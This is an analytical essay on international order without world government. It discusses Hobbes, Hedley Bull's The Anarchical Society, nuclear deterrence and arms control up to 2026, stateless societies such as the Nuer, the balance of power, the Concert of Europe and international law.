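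Sætra uses two examples to argue that separate states do badly. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, other governments sent money and equipment but would not fight, partly because they feared a wider war. He also argues that states have failed to limit climate change, although the United Nations' panel of climate scientists considers limiting it technically and economically possible. He finds Kant's league an inadequate remedy because its members would remain sovereign and nobody could coerce them.

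The best answer is to ask his question about a world government too. People would still disagree about religion, land and taxes, and a large enough rebellion would be a civil war, which Hobbes seems to have thought more terrible than war between states. If the world government itself became cruel, its subjects could not ask a foreign power for help or move abroad. Hobbes knew the value of being able to move abroad. He left England for Paris in 1640, fearing that his political writings had put him in danger, and wrote *Leviathan* there.

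People also have unequal reasons to consent to a world government. Hobbes's individuals all have a reason to accept a sovereign because they are all in danger, but in 2022 someone in Kharkiv had much more to gain from a world government than someone in Wellington, who already had a working state and no hostile army nearby. If people in safe countries refused, the world government would have to begin by conquering them. Sætra's example of climate change is also less persuasive than his example of war, because states have sometimes solved such problems by treaty. In 1987 they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and largely did.

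None of this proves that separate states are safer. Nobody has lived under a world government, so anyone who compares the two has to guess how often such a government would become tyrannical or break apart, and how destructive wars between states will become. Wendt, in 2003, and the American political scientist Daniel Deudney, in 2007, thought new weapons had changed which arrangement was safer. According to Rolf, both argued on explicitly Hobbesian grounds that states' interest in security gives them a reason to hand these weapons to some kind of global authority.

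## Did nuclear weapons make states as vulnerable as individuals?

Nuclear weapons made states almost as easy to destroy as people are to kill. They are therefore the hardest historical test of the view that states can bear anarchy because they are hard to destroy, which Bull took from Spinoza and Clausewitz. But destroying a state is still more dangerous for the attacker than killing a person. Someone who murders a sleeping neighbour has nothing more to fear from him, whereas a country that destroys another's cities may lose its own an hour later to missiles from a submarine.

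### Hobbes's equality restored

According to Lee's study notes on *The Anarchical Society*, Bull conceded that a single nuclear attack might wipe out a whole people, and that the weakest states might now be strong enough to destroy the strongest.

France had about 290 warheads in early 2025 by most estimates, while Russia had more than 5,000. France could not conquer Russia, but one French submarine carries sixteen missiles with several warheads each, enough to destroy many of Russia's largest cities.

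During the Cold War, commentators on Hobbes considered whether the spread of nuclear weapons could eventually make states equally vulnerable. Jaede cites Howard Warrender's 1957 book on Hobbes's theory of obligation and David Gauthier's *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969) on this question. If states became equally vulnerable, size would no longer protect them. Each state would have to fear a sudden attack from any other and might strike first, as Hobbes's individuals do. States would then have much the same reason as individuals to want a common power.

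So far this equality is incomplete, because only nine states have nuclear weapons. The rest can suffer a nuclear attack but cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons of their own.

### Herz and the hard shell

The political scientist John Herz thought nuclear weapons had changed what a state is. In *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State*, Herz (1957) called the sovereign state the "basic protective unit" of politics and doubted that it could still protect anyone.

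According to Stirk's *John H. Herz* (2005), Herz believed that sovereignty rested on the "hard shell" of military defences around a territory. Inside the shell a ruler could disarm rivals and enforce the law, and outsiders could interfere only by fighting their way in. Herz found this idea in Leibniz, who thought a prince was sovereign if he could compel his subjects and nobody could compel him except by war.

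Hobbes's remark about industry depends on a similar shell, since frontier forts help keep the farmer's fields safe. Herz thought that blockades, propaganda and bombers had already cracked the shell, and that nuclear weapons bypassed it. "Today, with impermeability gone, insecurity is all pervading," he wrote in 1959. He also pointed out that the bomb's victims don't have even a minimum chance of surviving by defending themselves. Hobbes's farmer could outlive her state by submitting to the conqueror, but a nuclear strike would give her no chance to submit.

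The worry that technology could leave states unable to protect their territory is older than nuclear weapons. Herz quotes a letter that Benjamin Franklin wrote after watching a balloon rise over Paris in 1783. Franklin asked what prince could afford enough troops to guard his whole country against ten thousand men descending from the clouds. He also hoped the invention might convince sovereigns of the folly of war.

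In *The Territorial State Revisited* (1968), Herz took back some of his earlier claims. According to Stirk, he now thought the 1957 essay had been somewhat rash and saw signs of a "new territoriality", though he feared it might be coming too late. He was right to reconsider. The League of Nations had turned away Liechtenstein, which could not defend itself, but the United Nations paid little attention to whether new members could. By 1968 it had more than 120 members, many of which had no hard shell to lose. A state that cannot shield its people from a nuclear attack can still run schools and courts, and most people never have to find out how well it would protect them.

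### Deudney's limit on anarchy

Daniel Deudney put the problem more generally in *Bounding Power* (2007). He argues that anarchy is compatible with security while the parties' capacity to do violence to one another, which he calls "violence interdependence", is limited, but not once it becomes intense. Better weapons and transport enlarge the area in which people can destroy one another, and therefore the area that needs some kind of government.

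This rule explains why Hobbes could be right about both kinds of anarchy in 1651. Two people near each other can kill each other in a minute, while a seventeenth-century army needed months to ruin a kingdom and usually failed. The rule also implies that his remark about states became unreliable once missiles could cross an ocean in half an hour.

Deudney proposes a world union with divided powers rather than Hobbes's sovereign, because governments also kill their own subjects. States in this union would restrain one another through common laws and strong arms control institutions. He thinks it could do without a powerful central state, partly because it would have no foreign enemies.

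In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, Craig agrees that nuclear weapons and anarchy do not belong together but doubts that Deudney's union would work. He argues that governments such as Russia's and China's would see it as American rule, and that only a world state with a monopoly on weapons of war could solve the problem.

Craig's main evidence comes from 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. American officials proposed that an international agency should inspect all countries and gradually take over American atomic materials and facilities. After news broke of Soviet atomic spying, President Truman sent the United Nations a harsher version, drawn up by the financier Bernard Baruch. Under this version, the United States would give up nothing until a full system of inspection was in place, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. Stalin, who already had a secret atomic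 project, would not accept this. Truman's government did not trust the Soviets either, and the American Joint Chiefs of Staff held that even a "99% guarantee" against cheating was not good enough.

Hobbes expected people to accept a common power once their danger became intolerable. In 1946 the danger also gave governments a reason to refuse one, because a more destructive weapon meant a greater loss for a government that disarmed if the other side cheated. This difficulty applies to Craig's world state at least as much as to Deudney's union.

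### Waltz on nuclear caution

Kenneth Waltz, the leading structural realist, thought nuclear weapons made anarchy safer, much as Franklin had hoped balloons would. In a conventional world, Waltz explained, a government is unsure whether it will win or lose, but "in a nuclear world, one is uncertain about surviving or being annihilated" (quoted in Diskaya, *Kenneth Waltz's Thermonuclear Dilemma*). A government may gamble on losing a province, but very few would gamble on losing every large city.

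Herz and Waltz agreed that no state can block a full nuclear attack. Waltz argued that a state can deter one if it is certain to retaliate, and this depends on several conditions.

Equal vulnerability need not lead states to behave like Hobbes's individuals, mainly because a state can still retaliate if enough of its weapons survive a surprise attack. If an attacker destroys 95 per cent of an enemy's 400 warheads, the remaining twenty can destroy twenty cities. Hobbes's individuals strike first because they cannot retaliate once they are dead. A state with submarines at sea can retaliate after an attack, so it has less to fear from waiting and its enemy has less to gain from surprise.

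Deterrence also requires the victim to know whom to punish. Satellites and radar can trace a missile to the country that launched it, but they can't show who sent a bomb hidden in a shipping container. Deterrence therefore works better against governments than against terrorists.

Leaders need time to decide, too. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine takes less. A president who trusts his submarines to survive an attack can wait to see whether an alarm is real. But both countries also keep missiles in silos at known locations, and an attack could destroy these missiles unless they are launched before the enemy's warheads arrive.

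The number of states with nuclear weapons may also matter. Herz pointed out that even two rational governments cannot be sure of each other's rationality. Each has to guess what the other will do, then what the other guesses about that guess, and so on without end. He wondered how anyone could do this with more than two players. Nine nuclear states make thirty-six pairs, although most of those pairs are not enemies. Waltz was much less worried, and wrote that "with more nuclear states the world will have a promising future". He expected new nuclear powers to become cautious for the same reasons as the old ones.

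None of these conditions is permanent. Craig describes strategists who think better intelligence, more accurate weapons and missile defences could let the United States fight and win a limited nuclear war. If a government came to believe it could find nearly all of an enemy's weapons, perhaps with the help of AI, both sides would again have a reason to strike first.

### The record since 1945

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and the great powers have not fought a third world war. Nuclear states have fought each other on a small scale, as the Soviet Union and China did on their border in 1969 and India and Pakistan did in Kashmir in 1999. They stopped well short of trying to destroy each other, as Waltz would have expected.

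There have also been close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1979 American warning screens showed a huge Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. In 1983 Soviet satellites registered sunlight on clouds as five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the alert as a false alarm, partly because he doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles.

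A defender of Waltz can say that people held back every time. But Arkhipov and Petrov were officers making hurried judgements with poor information, and someone else might have been on duty. These cases are better evidence that people fear nuclear war than that governments have it under control.

To see how much the long peace can prove, suppose the risk of nuclear war has been the same every year since 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. The table shows how likely 77 years of peace would then have been, and what the same risk would mean for the next hundred years.

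| Risk in any one year | Chance of no nuclear war in 77 years | Chance of at least one in the next 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 99% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |

The record is good evidence against a yearly risk as high as 5 per cent. But it is only about twice as likely at a risk of 0.1 per cent as at 1 per cent, so it does little to settle which is closer, though the difference matters greatly for the next century. The calculation also overstates the strength of this evidence, because it treats each year as a separate trial when most of the years belong to one long rivalry between the same two countries. And if a war had killed nearly everyone, hardly anybody would be left to study the record, so survivors will tend to find a peaceful past even if the risk was high.

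The record also cannot prove that nuclear weapons caused the peace, because nobody can rerun the period without them. Memories of the Second World War may have helped, as may a growing feeling that using such weapons is unthinkable.

Craig argues that anarchy and nuclear arsenals together point to an eventual nuclear war, because major war always remains possible under anarchy. That conclusion follows if the yearly risk stays above some fixed level, but not if the risk keeps falling. A risk that started at 1 per cent a year and halved every decade would add up to less than 20 per cent over all future time.

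### Arms control after New START

For half a century Washington and Moscow tried to reduce the danger by treaty. The last treaty limiting their long-range arsenals, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed for on-site inspections, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*.

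It is unclear whether an informal deal followed. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast from that week, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned a reported handshake agreement to do nothing drastic for six months. But the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* reports that the two countries have no arms control treaties, tacit understandings or talks on new treaties, for the first time since the 1970s. A six-month deal would have run out in August anyway. Some Cold War agreements on avoiding accidental war, including one from 1971, remain in force, but they do not limit arsenals.

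Russia offered to keep the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same. The United States did not accept, because China is enlarging its arsenal and the United States wants any new agreement to include China. China refuses, saying its arsenal is much smaller. Russia wants British and French weapons counted. France plans to build more and announced in March that it would no longer publish how many it has.

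Two rivals can agree to have the same number of weapons, but three armed rivals cannot each have as many as the other two combined. By Waltz's reasoning, a state that can surely retaliate does not need to match anyone's total. On that view, the expired limits matter less than the lost inspections, which had given each side a better idea of what the other had.

On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had agreed on this 41 years earlier, as Croucher (2026) points out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*. The three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no treaty negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).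 Putin said afterwards that nobody would force countries to comply with the declaration.

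## What counts as order, and can a society have it without a government?

Putin said that nobody would force governments to comply with the Shenzhen declaration, and the same is true of almost every agreement between governments. Governments keep most of their agreements anyway, and Hedley Bull counted this as order. In *The Anarchical Society* he defined order in social life as a pattern of activity that sustains the elementary goals of society. He named three such goals: some security against violence, confidence that others will keep their promises, and confidence that people's possessions will remain theirs. The definition does not mention government, so order does not require one by definition.

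### Order, regularity and rules

Bull's simplest example is a row of books, which has more order than a heap on the floor. But the order he cares about is an arrangement that serves a purpose. Books shelved by the colour of their spines follow a pattern too, though it won't help a reader find *Bleak House*.

Order is therefore more than regularity. Bull pointed out that violent conflict can also be regular, and that Hobbes's state of nature has a predictable pattern of distrust and attack. In the autumn of 1940, German bombers attacked London almost every night for two months. Londoners could plan around the raids, but this predictability did not make their lives secure, so it was not order in Bull's sense.

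Bull left rules out of the definition as well, although he thought nearly every society uses them. Had he defined order as obedience to rules, his claim that rules help to create order among states would have been true by definition. People can also produce order without trying to. *Class on Hedley Bull*, a set of university course notes, gives the example of a perfectly competitive market, in which buyers and sellers together use resources efficiently although none of them aims to. Similarly, two states might leave each other alone only because each fears the other's army. By Bull's definition that is order, even if neither state accepts any rule against invasion.

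### The three elementary goals

In a household, security against violence means that a child can take the last potato without expecting to be hit. Between states, it means that a family in Maastricht, a few kilometres from the Belgian border, does not expect Belgium to shell the city. Bull requires only some measure of security, since parents sometimes hit their children and states sometimes invade their neighbours.

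Promises let people plan. A father can work late because the mother has promised to collect their daughter from school. India and Pakistan divided the rivers of the Indus basin by treaty in 1960 and kept to it through wars in 1965, 1971 and 1999. For 65 years, Pakistani farmers planted crops on the assumption that the water would come. India suspended the treaty in April 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir.

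Possession is stable when, for example, a boy can leave his bicycle in the hall overnight because his sisters know whose it is. Bull's goal is only that possessions should not face constant and unlimited challenges, so it allows for some disagreement. Portugal has never accepted Spain's possession of Olivenza, a town that Spain took in 1801, but it does not send troops there.

Bull called these goals elementary because we would hardly describe a group of people as a society if they did not expect to be safe, to see promises kept or to hold on to their possessions. He called them primary because people need them to some degree before they can pursue much else. Villagers who expect a raid every night, for example, are unlikely to build a school. He also called them universal because all actual societies seem to take account of them.

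*Class on Hedley Bull* objects that the last point is redundant. If a group counts as a society only when its members' activity advances these goals, every society advances them by definition. The objection is correct, but Bull could restate the point as a claim about human groups in general, which an anthropologist could test.

### Hume and Hart on why people need rules

Bull drew on two philosophers who had asked what makes rules of this kind worth having. One of them, the eighteenth-century Scot David Hume, imagined people in *Of Justice* who would not need such rules. If nature gave everyone everything they could want, without any work, nobody would bother to divide things into mine and yours. The same would be true if everyone cared about strangers as much as about themselves. At the other extreme, the survivors of a shipwreck will grab whatever floats, whoever owns it.

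Rules of property are therefore useful only between these extremes, where goods are moderately scarce and people have limited generosity. Hume thought this was the normal human condition. In *Of the Origin of Justice and Property*, a section of his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, he observed that nature gave human beings countless wants and very little means of satisfying them. The same reasoning applies to governments, which have divided radio frequencies by treaty because there are too few for everyone, but have never divided sunlight, which is plentiful.

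Hume himself applied his rules to states, holding that stable possession, transfer by consent and the keeping of promises are duties of princes as well as of subjects. Two of these rules concern property and none concerns violence, so Bull's list is not quite Hume's. Hume also thought the duties were weaker for princes. UC Davis' *Notes on Hume's Treatise* quotes his maxim that princes have a system of morals "much more free" than that of private persons. In *Of Political Society*, he explained that people cannot survive without one another's company, which requires some regard for justice, whereas nations can survive without dealing with one another at all. Even so, he thought governments would not keep signing treaties if experience had shown that treaties had no influence.

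Bull's other source was H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher who taught him at Oxford, according to Mariutti (2017), in *Hedley Bull e a Sociedade Internacional*. Bull, in *The Concept of Order in World Politics*, particularly recommended Hart's account of "the simple truisms" behind the doctrine of natural law. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart listed five:

- People are vulnerable to attack.
- They are approximately equal, so nobody can dominate the rest alone for long. Even the strongest have to sleep.
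- Their altruism is limited.
- Their resources are limited.
- Their understanding and strength of will are limited, so some will break rules that benefit everyone, themselves included.

Hart argued that if people like this want to survive, their law or morality must restrict violence, protect some form of property and hold people to their promises. He called this the minimum content of natural law. Bull's elementary goals concern the same three things.

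The truisms about equality and weakness of will cause more trouble for a society without a government. Hart thought that because some people will break the rules, those willing to keep them need organised punishment to protect them. Approximate equality makes punishment practical, since one burglar cannot fight off a whole town. States have the same weaknesses of will but are far less equal in power, and Hart thought this inequality was one reason international law has no comparable system of sanctions.

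So the rough equality that makes individuals dangerous to one another in Hobbes's account also gives them, in Hart's, a reason to compromise and the means to restrain anyone who refuses. Hume wrote that if people lived among rational creatures too weak ever to make their resentment felt, humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not apply to them. This raises a problem for Bull's view that inequality helps order among states, since it suggests that a weak state can count on the rules only if it has some way to make stronger states suffer for breaking them, perhaps through an ally.

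### What the society of states tries to preserve

Besides the goals of all social life, Bull thought states share some goals of their own. His list runs roughly in order of priority:

1. the preservation of the system and society of states itself
2. the independence of each state
3. peace, meaning that war among members is the exception
4. the elementary goals of limited violence, kept promises and stable possession

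These goals can conflict. In April 1814 a British commander restored the Republic of Genoa, which Napoleon had annexed. The great powers soon gave it to the Kingdom of Sardinia to strengthen the barrier against France. They ended one small state's independence to support a balance of power that was supposed to protect the independence of the others. States can also give up peace to protect independence, as in 1991, when a US-led coalition went to war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait.

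The Genoese could fairly have asked why they should value this kind of order. Bull did not equate order with justice or claim that order must always come first, and he said that explaining how a practice supports order does not mean recommending it. Mariutti doubts this neutrality and reads the whole book as an uncompromising defence of state sovereignty. Bull admitted part of this charge, describing his argument as "an implicit defence of the states system" (quoted in Humphreys 2017, *Bull's Political Vision*).

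### System, society and world order

States form an international system when they have enough contact that each must take account of what the others do, an idea Bull took from the French sociologist Raymond Aron. They form an international society when they also recognise common interests, consider themselves bound by common rules and share in running common institutions. The Mongols and the peoples they invaded were part of a system, since a city in the path of a Mongol army had to take account of it, but they hardly formed a society.

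Martin Wight, Bull's mentor, believed that international societies had arisen only among peoples with a common culture, such as the ancient Greeks. If so, a society of all the world's states would be hard to explain. Bull replied, in effect, that governments can share rules without sharing a civilisation, as long as they all see that they have to coexist. He thought diplomats and other members of the elite did share a culture, which included English and modern science. *Taming the Anarchical Society* (Hall, 2012) suggests that Bull was partly offering reassurance. He was writing in the 1970s, when the European empires had almost disappeared and many of his colleagues feared that international society would collapse too.

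World order is a pattern of activity that sustains the elementary goals of social life for mankind as a whole, whether or not people live in states. It can fail while order among states survives. The Soviet police shot about 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938, by their own figures. These killings were a catastrophe for world order but did little damage to order among states, because the Soviet Union did not have to attack another country to carry them out.

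Bull thought that world order matters more than order among states, because states come and go while human beings remain. He valued order among states only as a means to world order. Mariutti asks how it could be a good means if, as Bull also believed, demands for justice across the world threaten the society of states. Bull feared that nobody could resist a world government, which is a reason to see the society of states as the lesser danger but doesn't show that it leads to something better.

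Companies, churches, trade unions and charities also act across borders. Bull placed them in a "world political system" of which states are only a part, and denied that these groups had become more important by 1977. Humphreys thinks Bull meant this judgement, like many of his others, only for his own time. Cities, businesses and campaign groups now set some of the standards for cutting carbon emissions, although they have not replaced governments.

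### Do shared rules cause the order?

The English School's account of order holds that states share some interests and rules and know that they do, and that these shared interests and rules cause some of the order among them. The first claim is descriptive and the second is explanatory, so they need different evidence. *Class on Hedley Bull* separates the two and points out that a critic can accept the first and reject the second. Couples on a dance floor, for example, may all know the steps but might avoid collisions just by watching one another.

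The descriptive claim is fairly easy to support. Governments accuse one another of breaking treaties and, as Bull noted against Hobbes, defend their wars by rules they expect others to accept. The Mongols, by contrast, claimed a mandate from Heaven that the peoples they attacked did not believe in. Bull's example of Nazi Germany following ordinary rules with its allies is weaker evidence, because it does not show that Germany shared rules with its enemies. Most realists accept the descriptive claim anyway.

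The explanatory claim is much harder to establish. Bull argued that even a government that cites a rule dishonestly is under some constraint, because it has to find a pretext that others might accept. On 31 August 1939, SS men, some in Polish uniforms, seized a German radio station at Gleiwitz so that Hitler could blame Poland for the war he was about to start. Hitler evidently wanted a pretext, but he easily invented one and invaded Poland the next day. The need for a pretext may still restrain governments that have to persuade a parliament or an ally.

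Bull also cites cases where states seem to act for the order as a whole, by fighting to enforce the law or preserve a balance of power. The war over Kuwait looks like such a case, since most members of the coalition had not been attacked. But Iraq had seized a large oilfield and was threatening to dominate the Gulf, so the United States also had self-interested reasons to fight.

Bull also notes that some rules survived even during the Second World War. Germany mostly followed the Geneva Convention in its treatment of British and American prisoners, while about three million Soviet prisoners died in German captivity. The Soviet Union had not joined the convention, so a supporter of Bull could take the difference in treatment as evidence that sharing a rule affected how Germany behaved. But Nazi racial ideology also ranked the two groups differently, and Britain could have retaliated against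 the German prisoners it held.

A critic can accept that rules influence states and still deny that they explain much of the order among them. E. H. Carr argued that powerful states have power over opinion, which helps them persuade others to accept rules that suit them. For example, a rule that any ship may sail the open sea is most useful to a country with a large navy. If the strong write the rules and everyone follows them, the rules are only the means by which power produces order. Better evidence for Bull would be a rule that changed how states behaved once they adopted it, while their power and other interests stayed much the same.

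Bull wrote that states make, interpret, enforce and adapt their rules, but Hall complains that Bull covers the process in barely three pages. Hall calls the theory "Hobbes minus Leviathan", because people or states acquire an orderly society without anyone to enforce its rules. He also doubts that a state can be aware of common interests the way a person can. Earlier members of the English School avoided this problem by writing about particular statesmen and diplomats, who had beliefs about the society they belonged to.

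### Societies without a state

Bull based his argument that enforcement does not have to come from a government partly on studies of peoples who had no government. The best known is *The Nuer* (1940), by the British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard. The Nuer were a cattle-herding people of about 200,000 in what is now South Sudan, and Evans-Pritchard described their political life as an "ordered anarchy".

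When one Nuer killed another, the victim's kin had a duty to take revenge. The killer could take refuge with a leopard-skin chief, who had ritual authority but no power to give orders. The chief negotiated between the families. The killer's kin were supposed to hand over forty or fifty cattle, often over several years, and the victim's kin were supposed to refuse at first, to show that they would not readily accept cattle in exchange for a life. Near neighbours usually settled quickly, since a feud made it impossible to share pastures, but distant groups might go on fighting for generations.

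Nuer alliances followed kinship. Two feuding branches of a family would join forces against a more distant branch, and all of them might unite against outsiders. Any attacker therefore had to expect opponents about as numerous as his own side. But the duty to pay compensation applied only within the tribe. The Nuer regularly raided the neighbouring Dinka for cattle, and during the nineteenth century they roughly quadrupled their territory, mostly by taking Dinka land.

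Bull took the comparison with states from the political scientist Roger Masters, who published it in 1964. According to Mariutti, Masters found that the Nuer and states both have no government above them to judge and punish, defend their own rights by force, and derive their obligations from custom and bargaining. He thought retaliation and restraint together could keep a rough order in both cases.

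Bull conceded that stateless societies differ from international society in several ways. They are small, their members usually share a culture, and people may obey rules because they believe spirits or ancestors will punish those who break them. Their groups also overlap, so a man may have relatives on both sides of a feud and a personal reason to end it. States claim exclusive authority over their people, and hostile governments have no such family ties to each other. Masters concluded that world politics is likely to be less stable than most stateless societies. Mariutti objects that stateless societies can be complex and that Bull exaggerated how alike their members were.

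Later research suggests that many of these societies were more violent than the phrase "ordered anarchy" implies. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker collected estimates for 27 non-state societies and calculated that war killed an average of about 524 people per 100,000 each year. His figure for the world in the twentieth century, including genocides and man-made famines, was about 60.

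Several anthropologists dispute the comparison. Brian Ferguson argued that Pinker's archaeological examples over-represent unusually violent places. Many of the living societies in such studies had already met colonists, whose guns and land seizures may have caused some of the fighting. In 2013 Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg examined 148 lethal incidents in 21 societies of nomadic foragers and found that a single person did the killing in more than half. They concluded that most of these deaths came from personal quarrels and similar causes, not war. This matters for the history of war, but it doesn't show that people in these societies were at low risk of being killed.

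Bull's claim that a society can have order without a government is consistent with high rates of killing, because he required only some security, and the Nuer had marriages, debts and herds that people mostly respected. But frequent killing weakens his objection to Hobbes's view that individuals need a common power to live in peace. Evans-Pritchard also could not observe how often the Nuer killed one another when no government was watching, because he studied them in the 1930s at the request of a colonial government that had recently subdued them with troops and aircraft.

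## How do the balance of power, great powers and law keep order without a ruler?

States, like the Nuer, have settled practices that do some of what a government would do. In *The Anarchical Society*, Bull (1977) called these practices institutions and discussed five: the balance of power, international law, diplomacy, war and the special role of the great powers. The balance of power supports the others, because a state that could defeat all the others combined would have little reason to obey a rule it disliked.

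### The balance of power

Suppose three states, A, B and C, have strengths of 5, 4 and 3. The stronger side wins any war, and a conqueror adds the loser's strength to its own. If A attacks C while B stays out, A grows to 8 and can then conquer B. If B helps C, their combined strength of 7 beats A's 5, so A has good reason not to attack. B should therefore help C to protect itself, even if it doesn't care about C or about peace.

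A could offer B a share of C instead. If they divide C equally, A ends up with 6.5 and B with 5.5. B would be stronger than before, but still weaker than A and without an ally. It should refuse any offer of less than two of C's three points, the share that would leave A and B with 6 each. That bargain would preserve the balance but destroy C, much as Austria, Prussia and Russia kept level with one another while they divided Poland.

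Bull distinguished balances of power that nobody intended from balances that states contrive. A balance is unintended if state B helps state C against state A only to save itself, or if two conquerors who each want everything happen to block each other. A contrived balance requires at least one state to aim for it, and in the most demanding case states give up gains to preserve it. Suppose A has 5 points of strength, B has 4 and C has 3, and B and C defeat A. If B took 3 of A's points, it would have 7 of the 12 and could dominate the other two states. To keep a lasting balance, B would have to leave A most of its strength.

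The allies who defeated Napoleon similarly left France a great power, with roughly the borders it had before the revolutionary wars. But Britain and Austria also wanted a counterweight to Russia, and a harsher peace might have brought down the restored French king.

Realists expect balances to result from each state's pursuit of its own power, so it matters whether such restraint was deliberate. *Class on Hedley Bull* suggests looking for patterns that make sense only if some states meant to preserve the balance as a whole. The peace with France is a possible example, though self-interest also explains much of it. *Hedley Bull and His Contribution to International Relations* (Hoffmann, 1986) attributes to Bull the compromise view that a balance can arise without anyone planning it, but that its stability depends largely on what the participants intend.

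### Does balancing usually work?

Waltz believed that states have balanced against hegemony, the control of other states by one dominant power, "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". Scholars had built balance of power theory mostly on modern European history, so more European evidence could not show that it held elsewhere. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, checked Waltz's claim against eight case studies covering more than two thousand years, including the Assyrian empire, the Greek cities and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India and ancient China. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) presented the same project as a book, *The Balance of Power in World History*.

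Kaufman and colleagues defined balancing strictly, so a state that joins the strongest power against a local rival does not count as balancing, even if the alliance makes it safer for a while. They also looked at states' efforts and the outcomes separately, since states might form the right alliances and still lose. In their cases, the outcome "over and over again" was hegemony.

The balance of power failed in ancient China, where the state of Qin conquered its six main rivals one after another between 230 and 221 BCE. Together they might have stopped it, but Qi, the last to fall, stayed out while Qin took the other five. According to traditional histories, Qin had bribed Qi's chief minister.

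The example with three states leaves out several reasons why balancing fails. In it, B knows that A is the danger, and no other state can fight on B's behalf. With six threatened states, each would rather let the others fight, and a clever conqueror can bribe some of them not to resist. They may also disagree about who the main threat is. Babylonia and the Medes destroyed Assyria's power at the end of the seventh century BCE, and Babylonia then took over much of its empire. A threatened state could instead copy the conqueror's army and administration, but people at home who profit from the old arrangements often resist.

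The example also assumes that a conqueror gains all the strength of the conquered. In practice, some empires spent more on controlling new provinces than they gained from them. Kaufman and colleagues expect hegemony to be more likely where rulers can govern distant land well enough to draw taxes and soldiers from it.

Europe may have escaped hegemony partly because new powers from its edges kept joining the system. Russia helped to defeat Napoleon, and both Russia and the United States helped to defeat Hitler. A system that covers the whole world has no outside powers left to join it.

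How often balancing fails depends partly on where one draws the system's boundary. The book treats the Roman world as a hierarchy because Rome dominated most of it, although Parthia, a powerful empire to the east, remained independent. Someone who counted Rome and Parthia as the two main powers of one system might call the same situation a balance. Even so, the evidence counts against the view that balances form reliably. Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), a blog post by a scholar who had reviewed four books on the subject, concludes that the strong versions of the theory cannot survive, though a weak one might. States sometimes balance, but a threatened state cannot count on others to help in time.

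### Great powers and the Concert of Europe

Inequality of power between states makes bargaining simpler. The 193 members of the United Nations form 18,528 pairs, while five great powers form only ten. If those five agree on a settlement, other states can rarely overturn it. A quarrel between two small states is also less likely to spread if the great powers refuse to take sides.

Bull thought great powers contribute to order by managing their relations with one another, including by controlling crises and limiting wars. They also contribute by using their superiority over other states, for instance by respecting one another's spheres of influence or by acting together. He thought this role requires legitimacy as well as strength. If other states don't regard it as legitimate, the great powers must use their strength to force them to comply.

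The best-known attempt at joint management is the Concert of Europe. In November 1815 Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia agreed to meet regularly to discuss the peace of Europe, and in 1818 they admitted France. Belgium shows the Concert at its best. The powers had given the Belgian provinces to the Dutch king as a barrier against France, but in August 1830 the Belgians rebelled. If France had annexed Belgium, or the eastern powers had sent armies to help the Dutch, a general war might have followed.

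The five powers met in London, recognised Belgium as independent and agreed that it should be neutral. The French king turned down the Belgian throne for his son, knowing that Britain would object. When the Dutch invaded in 1831, a French army drove them back and then went home. The great powers fought no war against one another from 1815 until 1854, when Britain and France went to war with Russia in the Crimea. The Concert probably helped keep the peace, but the powers were also exhausted by the wars against Napoleon and feared that another war would bring revolution.

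The great powers often kept this peace by overriding weaker peoples. The Belgians had to give up parts of Limburg and Luxembourg that had joined their revolt. In Naples, a revolution forced the king to accept a constitution in 1820, but the next year Austria, with Russian and Prussian support, sent an army and restored his absolute rule. Britain disliked the idea of a general right to put down revolutions but did nothing to help the Neapolitans.

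A defender of the Concert could say that small states suffer most when great powers fight, often on the small states' land. This gives small states a reason to want the great powers to agree in general, but the Neapolitans lost their constitution even though they were no threat to Austria's survival.

Ukrainians had a similar complaint in 2025. Trump and Putin met in Alaska that August to discuss the war in Ukraine without Ukrainian representatives. An American peace plan that November, drafted with Russian involvement, would have required Ukraine to give up land its army still held. Ukraine and its European allies objected, and American and Ukrainian negotiators revised the plan within days. Great powers find it easier to agree when the weaker party is absent, but they may still need its consent to carry out the agreement.

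### Law without police

In most countries a parliament makes the law, courts apply it and the police enforce it. Under international law, states do most of this themselves. They make treaties, which bind only the states that join, and they create customary law by following a practice because they think the law requires it. Each state is usually the first to judge whether it has broken a rule. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between states only if they have accepted its jurisdiction. A state that suffers a breach may respond by suspending its own obligations, for example by raising tariffs on the offender's goods.

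World trade shows how far this system can develop. Under the old trade rules, a government could veto a ruling against itself. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, describe how the World Trade Organization, founded in 1995, removed this veto. A ruling now takes effect unless every member, including the winner, rejects it. If the loser does not comply, the winner may retaliate. Appeals stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges, so a losing government can now leave a case unresolved by appealing.

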